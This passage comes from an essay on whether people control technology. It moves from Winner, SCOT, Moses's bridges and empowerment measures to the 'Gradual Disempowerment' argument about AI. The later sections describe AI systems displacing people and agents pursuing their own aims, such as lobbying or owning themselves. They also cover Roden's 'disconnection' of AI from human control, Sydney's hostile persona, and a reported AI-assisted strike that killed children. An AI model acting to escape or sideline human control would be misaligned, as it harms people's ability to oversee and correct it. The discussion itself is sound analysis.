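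Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, attacked this account in 2002, charging that Pinch and Bijker had relied on poor secondary sources and got parts of the history wrong. They replied in the same journal that corrections to the history did not undermine the method. That is a reasonable defence of the method, which other researchers have used on many other artefacts, but the bicycle illustrates it well only if the details are right. According to a familiar story, Dunlop tested his idea by rolling two wheels across his yard, and the one with the air tyre went further. If the story is true, he knew that the air tyre rolled more easily before any race demonstrated it. The term "redefinition" would then fit what the racing cyclists learned more closely than it fits the tyre's history as a whole.

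Even with that correction, the case refutes the idea that artefacts develop by one internal logic. In 1885, which bicycle was technically best depended on whom it was for. But the groups had fairly few designs to choose from. A wheel without gears could be no larger than the rider's legs allowed, whatever anybody thought of it. Once the safety bicycle had air tyres, it was both faster and less dangerous than the high-wheeler, so groups that had disagreed for years could choose the same machine. This is close to the situation in which Ellul's automatism holds, because one option was better by both of the main standards in dispute. The social explanation is most useful for the decade before that, when the standards still conflicted.

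### Contingent and steered outcomes

An outcome is contingent if different choices would have led to a different one. It is steered if a person or body compares the possible outcomes, picks one and can bring it about. SCOT's case studies are good evidence that the form of many artefacts is contingent. The question is whether they also show that anyone steers it.

Suppose ten groups each decide one feature of a new street, such as its width or its parking, and each feature has two options. Together they could produce 1,024 different streets (2¹⁰). A different decision by any one group would change the street, but each group has little power to get the particular street it wants. If the other nine groups decide independently and are equally likely to pick either option, a group's chance of getting the street it wants is 1 in 512, only twice what it would be if that group also chose at random.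 A council that decided all ten features could have whichever street it wanted.

Real groups care about some features more than others and can bargain, so they usually do better than this. Still, the example shows why SCOT does not refute technological drift. Winner never said that drift follows an internal logic, and one would expect drift in a history full of contending groups. For example, American cyclists campaigned for better roads in the 1880s and 1890s and unintentionally helped prepare the way for the car.

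*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) similarly distinguishes theories of control, which explain social order by people's intentions, from theories of contingency, which explain it by the combined effects of many small actors adapting to their circumstances. Joerges puts Winner among the theorists of control, mainly because of an example about bridges, but by Joerges's own definition drift belongs with contingency.

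Reverse adaptation is a different matter, because it concerns what people want. Racing cyclists had always wanted speed, so the air tyre did not change their ends, even though it came before the purpose that made it popular. Reverse adaptation would have occurred if people who once wanted a comfortable ride to work had come to judge bicycles by their speed because fast ones filled the shops. A study that stops at closure will not show whether that happened.

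Constructivists can accept all this and still deny that people have lost control. Aibar agrees that no key actor directs the process. But he points out that groups without technical training have often shaped artefacts, and he sees nothing in principle to stop others from doing the same. He also thinks closure is never final, and people can always reopen a settled design "provided that enough work is done".

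He and Winner disagree about how much work is enough. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner argues that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and that after the initial commitments this freedom "vanishes for all practical purposes". One of Winner's own examples fits neither position exactly. For decades architects and engineers designed buses, buildings and pavements that many disabled people could not use, mostly through neglect. In the 1970s disabled Americans organised, and designers began to change these designs. So the flexibility had not vanished, but using it has been slow. In 2022 New York's transit authority agreed to make almost all its subway stations accessible by 2055.

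### Politics in the design

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) called his approach a complement to social explanations of technology, not a replacement for them. He accepted the search for a machine's social origins but objected to stopping there, as if the machine itself made no difference once those origins were known.

Langdon Winner argued that artefacts can be political in two ways. In the simpler case, a design settles a dispute within a community. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled men they replaced, and he abandoned them after three years. By then they had broken the moulders' union, which was why he bought them. McCormick was in control of this outcome, and anyone who assumed that he wanted efficiency would have misunderstood it.

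Nobody seems to have planned the effects of the mechanical tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, along with tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the machine. The harvester cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the end of the 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Two researchers who studied the case concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner attributes the outcome to agricultural colleges, which had favoured large farms for decades and so given them an advantage before anyone began designing a harvester.

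The harvester is a better example of drift than the snowmobile in one respect, because it shows that a process no one steers can still favour some people over others. But people also made some large decisions along the way. At the end of 1964, Congress ended the programme that had brought growers Mexican farm workers, and many growers then turned to the machine. A farm workers' group later sued the university for spending public money on research that helped a few private interests.

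Winner also claims that some technologies require a particular political order, or at least suit it much better than any other. He quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state. But France has many reactors and remains a democracy. The weaker version, that nuclear power favours central control and secrecy, is more plausible, because plutonium must be guarded and the French government committed heavily to reactors in 1974 without a vote in parliament.

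### Robert Moses's bridges

The essay is most famous for three paragraphs about Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s onwards. About two hundred bridges cross the parkways he built on Long Island, and some leave only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Winner, following a 1974 biography by Robert Caro, wrote that Moses built the bridges low to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach.

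Joerges found that the evidence for this motive consisted of two interviews given decades later, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had noticed the low bridges while driving and bought a yardstick to measure one. Nearly all American parkways barred buses and lorries, so Moses didn't need low bridges to keep them out, and higher ones would have cost more. People could also reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. Moses reported in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was sending poorer families to Coney Island instead. Joerges still thinks Moses shared the racism of his class, and notes that Moses blocked a railway branch to the beach.

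Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper had a shorter objection, a bus timetable for Jones Beach. Berry (2015), writing on a historians' mailing list, recalls that they discussed publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". The timetable appeared with Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, but they did not conclude that it refuted the story. They called the story an urban legend that nobody could ever settle, and thought that artefacts were just as ambivalent. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replied that people who have to do something about a bridge need a fairly definite version of the facts, and that a version that stays open forever is impractical and often boring.

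He is right about that, and there is some evidence to go on here. A timetable showing that buses go to the beach is weak evidence of what Moses intended decades earlier. Another historian on the mailing list, Thomas Haigh, suspected that Caro had been right at first and that buses had since become lower. In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared bridge clearances and found that they averaged about nine feet on Moses's Southern State Parkway and a little over ten on similar parkways north of the city. This makes Caro's story more likely than Joerges allowed, although a twelve-foot bus would have been too tall for the average bridge in either group.

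Even if the story is true, it is a poor example of technology out of control, because Moses had a goal and chose a means to achieve it, as the tool-use view says people do. Winner's larger argument depends on how long such a decision lasts. Whatever Moses intended, a later parks commissioner could quickly repeal a rule against buses, but raising two hundred bridges would take years and a great deal of money.

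### Winner opens the black box

Engineers call a device a black box when they use it without looking inside. Constructivists proposed to open the box and show the disputes that had produced the device. Winner first answered them at a conference in Puerto Rico in 1991, and published his reply in 1993 as "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty".

He complained first that constructivists explain why one design prevails but then lose interest in its effects on people. Aibar replies that effects are still worth studying, but that researchers can no longer treat society as something a finished technology affects from outside. He points to constructive technology assessment, which tries to influence a design while engineers are still working on it instead of forecasting its effects afterwards. That may well be better policy, but it doesn't help establish what happened to 32,000 farm workers.

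A second complaint was that SCOT tends to overlook people who have no say. If researchers identify groups by what their members say about an artefact, they will tend to miss anyone who has not yet had reason or opportunity to say anything. The poorer Skolt families of 1962 could not have appeared in a study of the snowmobile's design. Pinch and Bijker did count opponents of cycling as a relevant group, so SCOT is broader than this complaint suggests. Aibar adds that groups have unequal power and that closure is seldom a democratic agreement. But researchers can recognise that a group is weak only if they know it exists, and it helps to start from the people a technology affects and work back to its designers.

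Winner also thought that constructivists focused on disputes over particular machines and overlooked the deeper economic and cultural patterns that limit what anyone proposes. One such pattern is the colleges' long preference for large farms, which a study of the harvester's designers alone could easily miss. Stewart Russell had criticised the programme earlier, and in *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology* Pinch and Bijker answered that they had "no serious quarrel" with his general approach. *The Social Construction of Technology*, an essay on structural considerations, proposes repairing the method by adding ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations. This seems the right response, since the four original concepts do not prevent a researcher from asking why some groups have more money or better access than others.

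His last complaint was that constructivists had made a habit of neutrality, when he wanted scholars to have a moral standpoint from which to oppose a pattern of technical development. Aibar answers that their relativism is only a method. A historian can refuse to explain a machine's success by its efficiency and still think the machine is a disgrace. Aibar also says that weaker groups usually know their own interests but lack the means to act on them, so he doubts that they need moral advice from scholars.

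This refutes the charge that SCOT makes moral judgement impossible. It is less helpful for the people in Winner's account of drift, who often don't learn what their interest is until the technology has spread. Aibar conceded that his colleagues paid too little attention to politics, and agreed with Winner that they risked becoming purely academic. Despite his criticism of the field, Winner received a share of the Society for Social Studies of Science's Bernal Prize in 2020, as Nordmann records.

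### Feenberg and the Minitel

In *Critical Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg combines detailed studies of particular designs with the broader criticism of technological civilisation that he found in Heidegger, the Frankfurt School and Marxist studies of work. He holds that technical principles usually leave engineers with several acceptable designs, and that the choice among them reflects the interests of whoever has power at the time. Once a design is in use, people take it for a technical necessity. They can still challenge it, and he wants them to have more say in such choices.

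Feenberg's favourite example is the Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone administration began giving to subscribers in the early 1980s. Officials meant it to replace the printed directory and provide information such as train times and news. On an early service in Strasbourg, users found a way to send each other messages, and other services soon offered messaging to everyone. This turned a machine designed for distributing information into a means of conversation. Much of the messaging was flirtation between strangers, and in 1985 the traffic overloaded the national data network.

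This is strong evidence that a technology's purpose can still change after its owners have settled on it, even when the owner is a centralised state. It is weaker evidence of democratic control, because the users never met to decide what the Minitel was for. Each wanted to talk to somebody, and the new purpose emerged from their separate actions, as it had with the air tyre. The new purpose also suited the administration, which charged by the minute. If messaging had cost it money, its officials could have shut the services down.

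Another of Feenberg's cases comes closer to steering a technology. In the first half of the nineteenth century, exploding boilers killed thousands of people on American steamboats. Engineers knew how to build safer boilers, but these cost more, and passengers buying a ticket could not tell which boilers were safe. In 1852, 36 years after the first deadly explosion on the western rivers, Congress passed a law that required regular inspections and pressure tests, and explosions became less common. Shipowners still built the boats for profit, but a public body had compared two kinds of boiler and made the owners use the safer one.

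## Control, agency and responsibility

The boiler law changed what shipowners did, which is good evidence that Congress controlled at least that part of the steamboat business. It is harder to say what would show that people have lost control of a system and nobody has taken it. Helplessness isn't enough, because the workers in Marx's factory were helpless while its owners gave the orders. A terrible result isn't enough either, because someone may have wanted it or made a mistake.

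### Three tests

One could test whether people have lost control of a technological system by replacing the people in charge, changing what the public wants, or trying to undo the system. If leaders with different aims get the same result, the old leaders' aims probably weren't the cause. If the result survives a change in public opinion, the system isn't simply giving people what they ask for. If a determined attempt to undo the system fails, the system hasn't lasted merely because nobody tried to undo it. If the outcome stays the same in all three cases, the claim that people have lost control has some substance.

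If an outcome stays the same after the leaders are replaced, that alone doesn't show that no one controls it. A city's sewers run in much the same way under every mayor because nearly all residents want them to keep running. New leaders may also inherit officials, contractors and creditors, any of whom might be directing the outcome.

Public wishes are harder to vary, because a system that shapes what people want may prevent the change that would test it. People can also agree on what they want and still be unable to act on it. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, argue that a collection of people has an ability only if its members would coordinate when each of them cared enough, and that the mere possibility of coordination isn't sufficient. They were defending the republican theory of freedom, which holds that a person is unfree if others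 have an unchecked power to interfere with her, even if they never use it. Critics had objected that any group of strangers could gang up on anyone, so nobody would ever be free. Ingham and Lovett reply that most groups could not organise to do it.

Their condition makes the test of public wishes more exact. Suppose that 1,000 residents must attend a hearing to stop a new road. A resident who expects only 50 others to come would achieve nothing by going, however much she hates the road. If everyone expects the same, stronger feelings won't change the result. If a residents' association then announces that 1,200 people have promised to attend, the same feelings may be enough to stop the road, and the residents have gained control without any change in what they want.

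When an attempt at reversal fails, the tester has to find out why. If it failed because a company bribed the legislature, the company has control, but if it failed because the water pumps stopped, the dependence is technical. The tester should also define beforehand what counts as the same outcome. "Continued technical growth" covers nearly anything, which was the problem with Ellul's theory, while "another coal-fired power station within ten years" is specific enough to turn out false. The tests apply only to particular systems, because nobody can replace the leaders of technology as a whole.

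### Epistemological Luddism

Winner ends *Autonomous Technology* by proposing that people agree in advance to disconnect a system for a time and study what happens. He calls this "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, though he does not propose destroying anything. A group might give up cars, television or the telephone, and record the needs, habits and discomforts that emerged. Its members would then decide whether to take the device back, and on what terms. People who wanted to reform a school or a public agency could disconnect one of its crucial links in the same way, to find out what the institution was doing. Winner expects the usual result to be chaos and confusion, which he counts as data. He thinks the best experiments would be refusals to repair systems as they break down.

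Strikes sometimes provide such an experiment by accident. In February 2014 a two-day strike closed many stations on the London Underground, and commuters had to find other ways to work. The economists Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found from travel-card records that about one in twenty of those affected kept to a new route afterwards. These people had apparently been using a worse route out of habit. The rest went back, which suggests that most of them had good reason to prefer their usual route.

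Disconnecting a technology briefly can make it look more or less necessary than it is. A family that gives up its car for a week will miss appointments, whereas a family without one for ten years may move closer to work. But a town could also live for a week on the food in its cupboards and wrongly conclude that it didn't need lorries. Winner rightly rules out any act that would endanger life, but this makes the method unusable where dependence is greatest, as with a city's electricity supply.

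### The Kaiser and the railway timetable

One of Winner's cases is an attempted reversal by a man with full formal authority to order it. On 1 August 1914 Germany mobilised under the Schlieffen plan, which required a quick victory over France before the army turned on Russia. Winner takes the details from the historian Barbara Tuchman. A single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many again for its supplies, and Germany had 40 corps. The timetable specified how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time.

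Later that day the Kaiser heard from his ambassador in London that Britain might keep France neutral. He ordered the advance on France stopped so that the army could turn east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him it could not be done, because the arrangements had taken a year to complete and an army sent east without them would be a disorganised mob.

Tuchman cites evidence that Germany could have redirected its forces east. After the war General Hermann von Staab, who had run the general staff's railway section, published a plan showing how he could have sent four of the seven armies east by the middle of August. Staab was defending his department's reputation, and nobody could test his plan. But the general staff had also kept a plan for an eastern deployment up to date until 1913, and let it lapse under Moltke. Some of the rigidity that Moltke attributed to the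 railways therefore came from a recent decision about which plans to maintain.

The case doesn't pass the three tests. A different chief of staff might well have asked Staab. The Kaiser himself told Moltke that his uncle, a famous earlier chief, would have given a different answer. The public's wishes had little chance to matter. Hundreds of thousands of Germans had joined socialist demonstrations against war in the last week of July, but the socialist deputies voted to fund it on 4 August. The Kaiser's attempt to reverse course lasted only a few hours, because late on 1 August he learned that the British offer was a misunderstanding and told Moltke to go ahead.

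As Winner says, the Kaiser's loss of control was a perceived one, but it had real effects. He knew how to start the mobilisation but not how to redirect it, so he could not control trains that a railway general could perhaps have turned round. Whether the loss was actual or only perceived matters most for the remedy. If Staab was right that the trains could be redirected, the Kaiser needed a second opinion, but if Moltke was right that they could not, Germany needed to have made more flexible plans years earlier.

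### Bombing North Vietnam

People can also believe they have control when they don't. In the summer of 1966 the American government was bombing North Vietnam to break its will to fight and cut off supplies to the war in the South. Scientists working for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advised the Pentagon, studied the results for months. They concluded that as of July the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support the war at its current level. It had also strengthened popular support for the government in Hanoi.

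Intelligence officers had counted the bridges, roads and railway tracks that the bombs destroyed. But they assessed the bombing of the North separately from the war in the South, and did not systematically study how one affected the other. The evaluators found no firm basis for saying whether any feasible amount of bombing would achieve its aims. They then recommended a barrier of sensors and weapons across the demilitarised zone. They expected the North Vietnamese to overcome it, so it would need repeated improvement.

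During this period, the military can fairly be described as unable to see its own failure, although outsiders could see it within a few months. Once the report was finished, ignorance no longer explained why the bombing increased. McNamara, still secretary of defense, advised President Johnson in October 1966 to stop increasing it, but American aircraft dropped more bombs on the North in 1967 than in 1966. Johnson was able to reverse the bombing, since he ended it in the North in November 1968. He had controlled the bombing throughout, but not its effect on the will of the North Vietnamese, which it was meant to weaken.

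### Influence measured in bits

Researchers in artificial life and robotics have a measure of influence that captures part of this difference. They call it empowerment, and Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as the options available and visible to an organism. More exactly, it is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later situation, as the agent perceives it. In Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, the definition is

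*E* = max *I*(*S*; *A*), where *I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*).

*A* is the action and *S* is what the agent later senses. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about *S* before the action is known, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Their difference is the information that the action carries about *S*. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

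If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach. A switch that turns a lamp on or off gives 1 bit, a switch with four distinct settings gives 2, and a disconnected switch gives none. Salge and colleagues stress that the measure combines control with the ability to observe it, so an effect the agent can't sense adds nothing. An agent's empowerment therefore depends greatly on which effects we choose to observe. The American air force had plenty of empowerment in 1966 if we measure its effect on bridges but, according to the evaluators' findings, almost none if we measure its effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war.

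Empowerment can also be high for someone who gets nothing she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant programmed to maximise a person's empowerment may give her broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal she might have. For example, a woman locked in a lobby with eight light switches can choose from 256 patterns of lights, which gives her 8 bits of empowerment. She would rather have one switch that opened the door, even though it would give her only 1 bit.

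### One bit each

When there are several agents, each may have influence while none can get the result they all prefer. The two rival states, North and South, both adopt a weapon although both would be better off if neither did. Each has two options and sees the joint result of both choices. Once North's choice is known, only South's is uncertain, so if the two choose independently, the information that North's action carries about the result equals the uncertainty about North's own choice. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when North is equally likely to choose either option. The same is true of South.

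Suppose the two states sign a treaty with inspections and penalties, so that both hold back. Each can still adopt the weapon and take the penalty, so each still has 1 bit of empowerment, but they have moved from an outcome neither wanted to one both prefer. If the treaty instead destroyed every factory that could make the weapon, each state would have only one option and its empowerment would fall to zero, but the outcome would be the same. Individual influence and collective control are therefore different quantities, and one can rise while the other falls.

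One could treat North and South as a single agent with four joint actions, which would have 2 bits. But that assumes that something can choose the joint action, which is the point in question. By this count, the two states would have the same 2 bits with or without a treaty.

Measuring power by goals instead of information helps less than one might expect. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power by how many possible goals she could attain and how reliably. It leaves out which goals she actually has, because people's goals change and are hard to identify. Someone who can choose among *k* goals and be sure of attaining any of them has log₂ *k* bits of power. If South is certain to adopt the weapon, North can still bring about either of two joint results, which is 1 bit. If a treaty ensures that South holds back, North can bring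 about either of two different results, which is also 1 bit. The treaty lets North bring about a world without the weapon, but a measure that counts every result equally as a goal gives the same value with or without the treaty. Counting only goals that people might plausibly have would show the difference.

Heitzig and Potham combine their measures of each individual's power into one for the whole population, giving extra weight to people with little power. This is a good safeguard against increasing a few people's power while reducing everyone else's. But their formula for the population's present power depends only on the individual measures, so it gives the same result for two societies whose members have equal individual power, even if only one of the societies can act collectively.

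In simulations, agents that each pursue their own influence can produce a pattern none of them aimed at. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, calculated empowerment for several agents at once, with each treating the others' actions as interference. In a simulated flock of 125, agents that maximised their own empowerment split into two bands moving in opposite directions, whereas such flocks usually settle on a common heading.

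Increasing one agent's influence can also reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant maximised their combined empowerment instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in only 52 per cent of the layouts and did not change significantly in the others. The user also did worse at the task.

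In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, the sociologist James Coleman (1968) separated the members' power to start or prevent action from the power of the whole body to act. His method is to count each possible combination of members who might vote in favour once, then work out what share of these combinations would carry a motion.

The United Nations Security Council originally had five permanent members, each with a veto, and six others, and a resolution needed seven votes. Of the 2,048 possible combinations of yes and no votes, only 57 pass, or 2.8 per cent. The Council later grew to 15 members and required nine votes, which lowered the share to 2.6 per cent (848 of 32,768). Any permanent member can block a resolution alone, which leaves the Council as a whole with very little power to act. Coleman thought the difficulty of restraining water pollution and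 other public nuisances had a similar cause. He also warned that such figures describe only what the rules allow, not how members will vote. The permanent members agree far more often than they would by tossing coins. Still, the calculation shows how a group can lack control even though its members have plenty of power and no one has taken anything from them.

### Excuses for everyone

Winner thought that large systems make it much too easy to conclude that nobody is to blame for an outcome nobody controlled. Ordinary ethics excuses a driver who hits a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a speeding car. In a complex organisation, everyone has excuses of this kind, so its structure amounts to "vast webs of extenuating circumstances".

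Winner's example is the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968. Lieutenant William Calley's defence argued that he was a cipher in the army's vast machine. His superiors said they were too far away to know what was happening. Winner observes that closeness and distance both served as excuses, and that everyone but the victims was safe. A court martial did convict Calley, but nobody above him. Winner also describes "plausible deniability", in which officials arrange not to receive certain information so that they can later say truthfully that they didn't know.

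Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, made technology part of his excuse. He told the Nuremberg tribunal that the more technological the world becomes, the greater the danger, and wrote in his memoirs that Hitler had been the first to use the implements of technology to multiply crime. This may be true, but it leaves out Speer's own actions. He had asked for forced labour, and the tribunal sentenced him to twenty years in prison, mainly for using it.

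Adolf Eichmann's lawyers argued in Jerusalem in 1961 that he was only a small cog. Winner describes him as a man in charge of railway lines, which understates his role. Eichmann ran the office that organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. He also did more than a cog would when he could not get trains in Budapest in November 1944. He found another way, and had tens of thousands of people marched towards the Austrian border on foot. The court also rejected distance as an excuse, holding that responsibility generally increases with distance from the person who does the killing.

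Because of these pleas, some critics regard the autonomous technology thesis as an alibi. Winner anticipated the objection and called the plea of being technology's humble victim intelligible but unjustifiable. He is right, though he doesn't explain why the plea fails. People who make it confuse control over a result with responsibility for their part in it. Suppose that five officials vote on an unlawful order, three votes are enough, and all five vote yes. Each can truthfully say that the order would have passed without his vote. If that were an excuse, none of them would be to blame for an order they all deliberately approved.

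For the same reason, the test of replacing the people in charge doesn't measure guilt. If another officer would have sent the same trains in Eichmann's place, that would be evidence that Eichmann did not control whether the deportations took place, but he still organised them. The alibi objection is therefore a good reason to reject the excuse, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false.

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody meant any harm and each contribution was small and lawful, as with the first snowmobiles. It would be unfair to blame the four herders who bought them in 1962, since they could hardly have known what would follow. Later, people who know what is happening and have the power to change it can be at fault for doing nothing. Winner doubts that teaching engineers ethics helps much if they then work in an organisation that "mocks the very idea of responsible conduct".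 An organisation can help by deciding in advance who must be told of a problem and who has the authority to stop work, which would also make it harder to plausibly deny responsibility.

A recent case shows how hard it still is to establish who did what. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September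 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). A human decision is a safeguard only if that person has the time and information to refuse, and 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many people may have shared the work. If officials did ignore warnings, particular people could have prevented the deaths, and the failure was negligence rather than a loss of control.

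## Gradual disempowerment by AI

Ellul and Winner described people who had lost control of systems that still depended on them. An electricity company can lose any one household, but it cannot operate without customers or engineers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence, and with it a protection that people have hardly noticed.

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls an institution aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want, and considers today's economies, cultures and states fairly well aligned, though far from perfectly. People achieve some of this alignment deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The rest is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, consent and participation. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably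 content, even if it cares nothing for them.

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them.
2. AI can increasingly replace people in the economy, culture and the state.
3. Competition rewards the firms and governments that make the replacement.
4. As institutions come to need people less, implicit alignment weakens, and deliberate control weakens with it.
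5. Losses of influence in one domain cause losses in the others.
6. Therefore, unless people find a way to prevent it, they could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, and eventually perhaps the means to survive.

Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to seek power. Each system could do exactly what its owner asks while the economy moves away from what people want, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they do not say that the outcome is certain.

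### Work, culture and the state

In the economy, wages link what people want to what firms produce. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. People earn money by being useful to firms and spend it on things like coffee, so firms produce coffee. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and firms have less reason to produce what everyone else wants.

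Wages may give little warning of this. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Expectations can also speed up the change. A student who thinks AI will soon translate better than she can has little reason to spend four years training as a translator. If enough students agree with her, companies will run short of translators and buy the software even if it still translates worse than people do.

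People could lose influence over the economy while getting richer. Suppose consumers direct 70 of every 100 units of production today. The economy then grows twentyfold, mostly to build and run computers, and consumers spend twice as much. They now direct 140 of 2,000 units, or 7 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

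On culture, "Gradual Disempowerment" treats beliefs and customs as competing to spread. Until now they have needed people to hold them and pass them on, which limited the harm they could do, because a community that adopted a sufficiently destructive belief tended to fail, and the belief died out with it. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to each other's material could keep a destructive idea in circulation however much it harmed people.

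Their early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and companies included this text in the training data for later models. Some of those models could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public writing, but people did most of the spreading because Sydney fascinated them.

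For the state, the clearest mechanism is tax. Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue from wages and 20 from AI companies. A proposed policy would cut wages by a tenth and raise AI companies' profits by a fifth, perhaps by giving data centres priority access to electricity. The government would lose 8 units and gain 4, so it has a financial reason to refuse. If 20 units came from wages and 80 from AI companies, it would lose 2 and gain 16, and would have a financial reason to adopt the policy even if officials' opinion of the citizens had not changed.

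### Competition and spread

The third premise applies Dafoe's selection mechanism to firms and states deciding how much authority to give AI. A trading firm whose managers review every decision will lose business to one whose AI acts at once, provided the AI's decisions are good enough. They will not always be good enough. Where courts or customers punish mistakes heavily, as in medicine, human review may pay for itself for a long time.

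Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three domains may fail to restrain one another because influence can run in any direction. States regulate markets and public opinion influences states, but tobacco companies, to use their example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. They also argue that a remedy in one domain can move the problem to another. For example, a government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

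The total loss of influence depends on the size of these further losses, which the paper does not estimate. Suppose people lose 10 units of influence over the economy, and each loss causes a further loss *g* times as large elsewhere. If *g* is 0.5, the further losses are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, so the total is bad but limited to 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. The tobacco case shows that *g* can be above zero, but people would lose nearly all their influence only if *g* were large or the first loss were very large.

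### Comparison with Ellul and Winner

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites neither Ellul nor Winner, but much of it would have been familiar to them. In the scenario it describes, people lose control without anyone seizing power. Managers, officials and customers each do what makes sense in their own situation, as the snowmobile buyers did, and together they produce a result none of them chose. Small improvements accumulate, much as in Ellul's self-augmentation.

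In both accounts, purposes change to fit the system. In Winner's example, students practised whatever a computer could score. Kulveit and colleagues expect artists to make work that suits AI systems, as some already do for recommendation algorithms, and laws to become easier for machines to process than for people to read. But reverse adaptation changes what people want, whereas in much of gradual disempowerment people still want the same things and institutions stop responding to them.

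The main difference between the older thesis and gradual disempowerment is whether systems need people. Ellul's automated factory still needed trained staff, and Winner's soldier and clerk were working parts of their organisations. Both writers deplored this dependence on people as parts, but being needed gives people some power, because soldiers can refuse to fire and clerks can stay at home. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose that power once AI can do these jobs.

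The remedies therefore differ. If a town tried Winner's experiment and gave up AI for a month, its residents would still learn how much they relied on it, but they would put little pressure on an economy that no longer depended on their work or spending.

Unlike power grids and freeways, AI systems may also act as agents. They can already pursue a goal over many steps, and in future they might run companies or even, in effect, own themselves. Neither Ellul nor Winner expected machines to have a will of their own, so they offer little guidance on AI agents. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* does not require AI systems to have their own aims, but it becomes more worrying if they do, since an AI system told to raise a company's profits may work out for itself that lobbying would help.

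The philosopher David Roden has applied his revised version of Ellul's theory to AI. In *Posthuman Life* (2014) he considers what he calls a disconnection, in which beings that come from human technology, such as very capable AI systems, become able to act outside the whole network of institutions and techniques that depends on humans. Because he thinks nobody controls the course of technical change, he doubts that anyone could reliably prevent a disconnection. He also doubts that people could judge beforehand whether it would be good or bad. Kulveit and colleagues describe something closer to the reverse, in which AI stays in the network and people become marginal to it.

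### The objection from past alarms

People have been warning about runaway technology since at least the early nineteenth century, and life has mostly improved. Worldwide life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950, shortly before Ellul published his book, to about 73 in 2023. This record is a reason for some skepticism about new warnings.

The improvement was sometimes slow. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent, so some weavers may have died before they benefited from the machines. Wages did catch up later, so the objection still holds.

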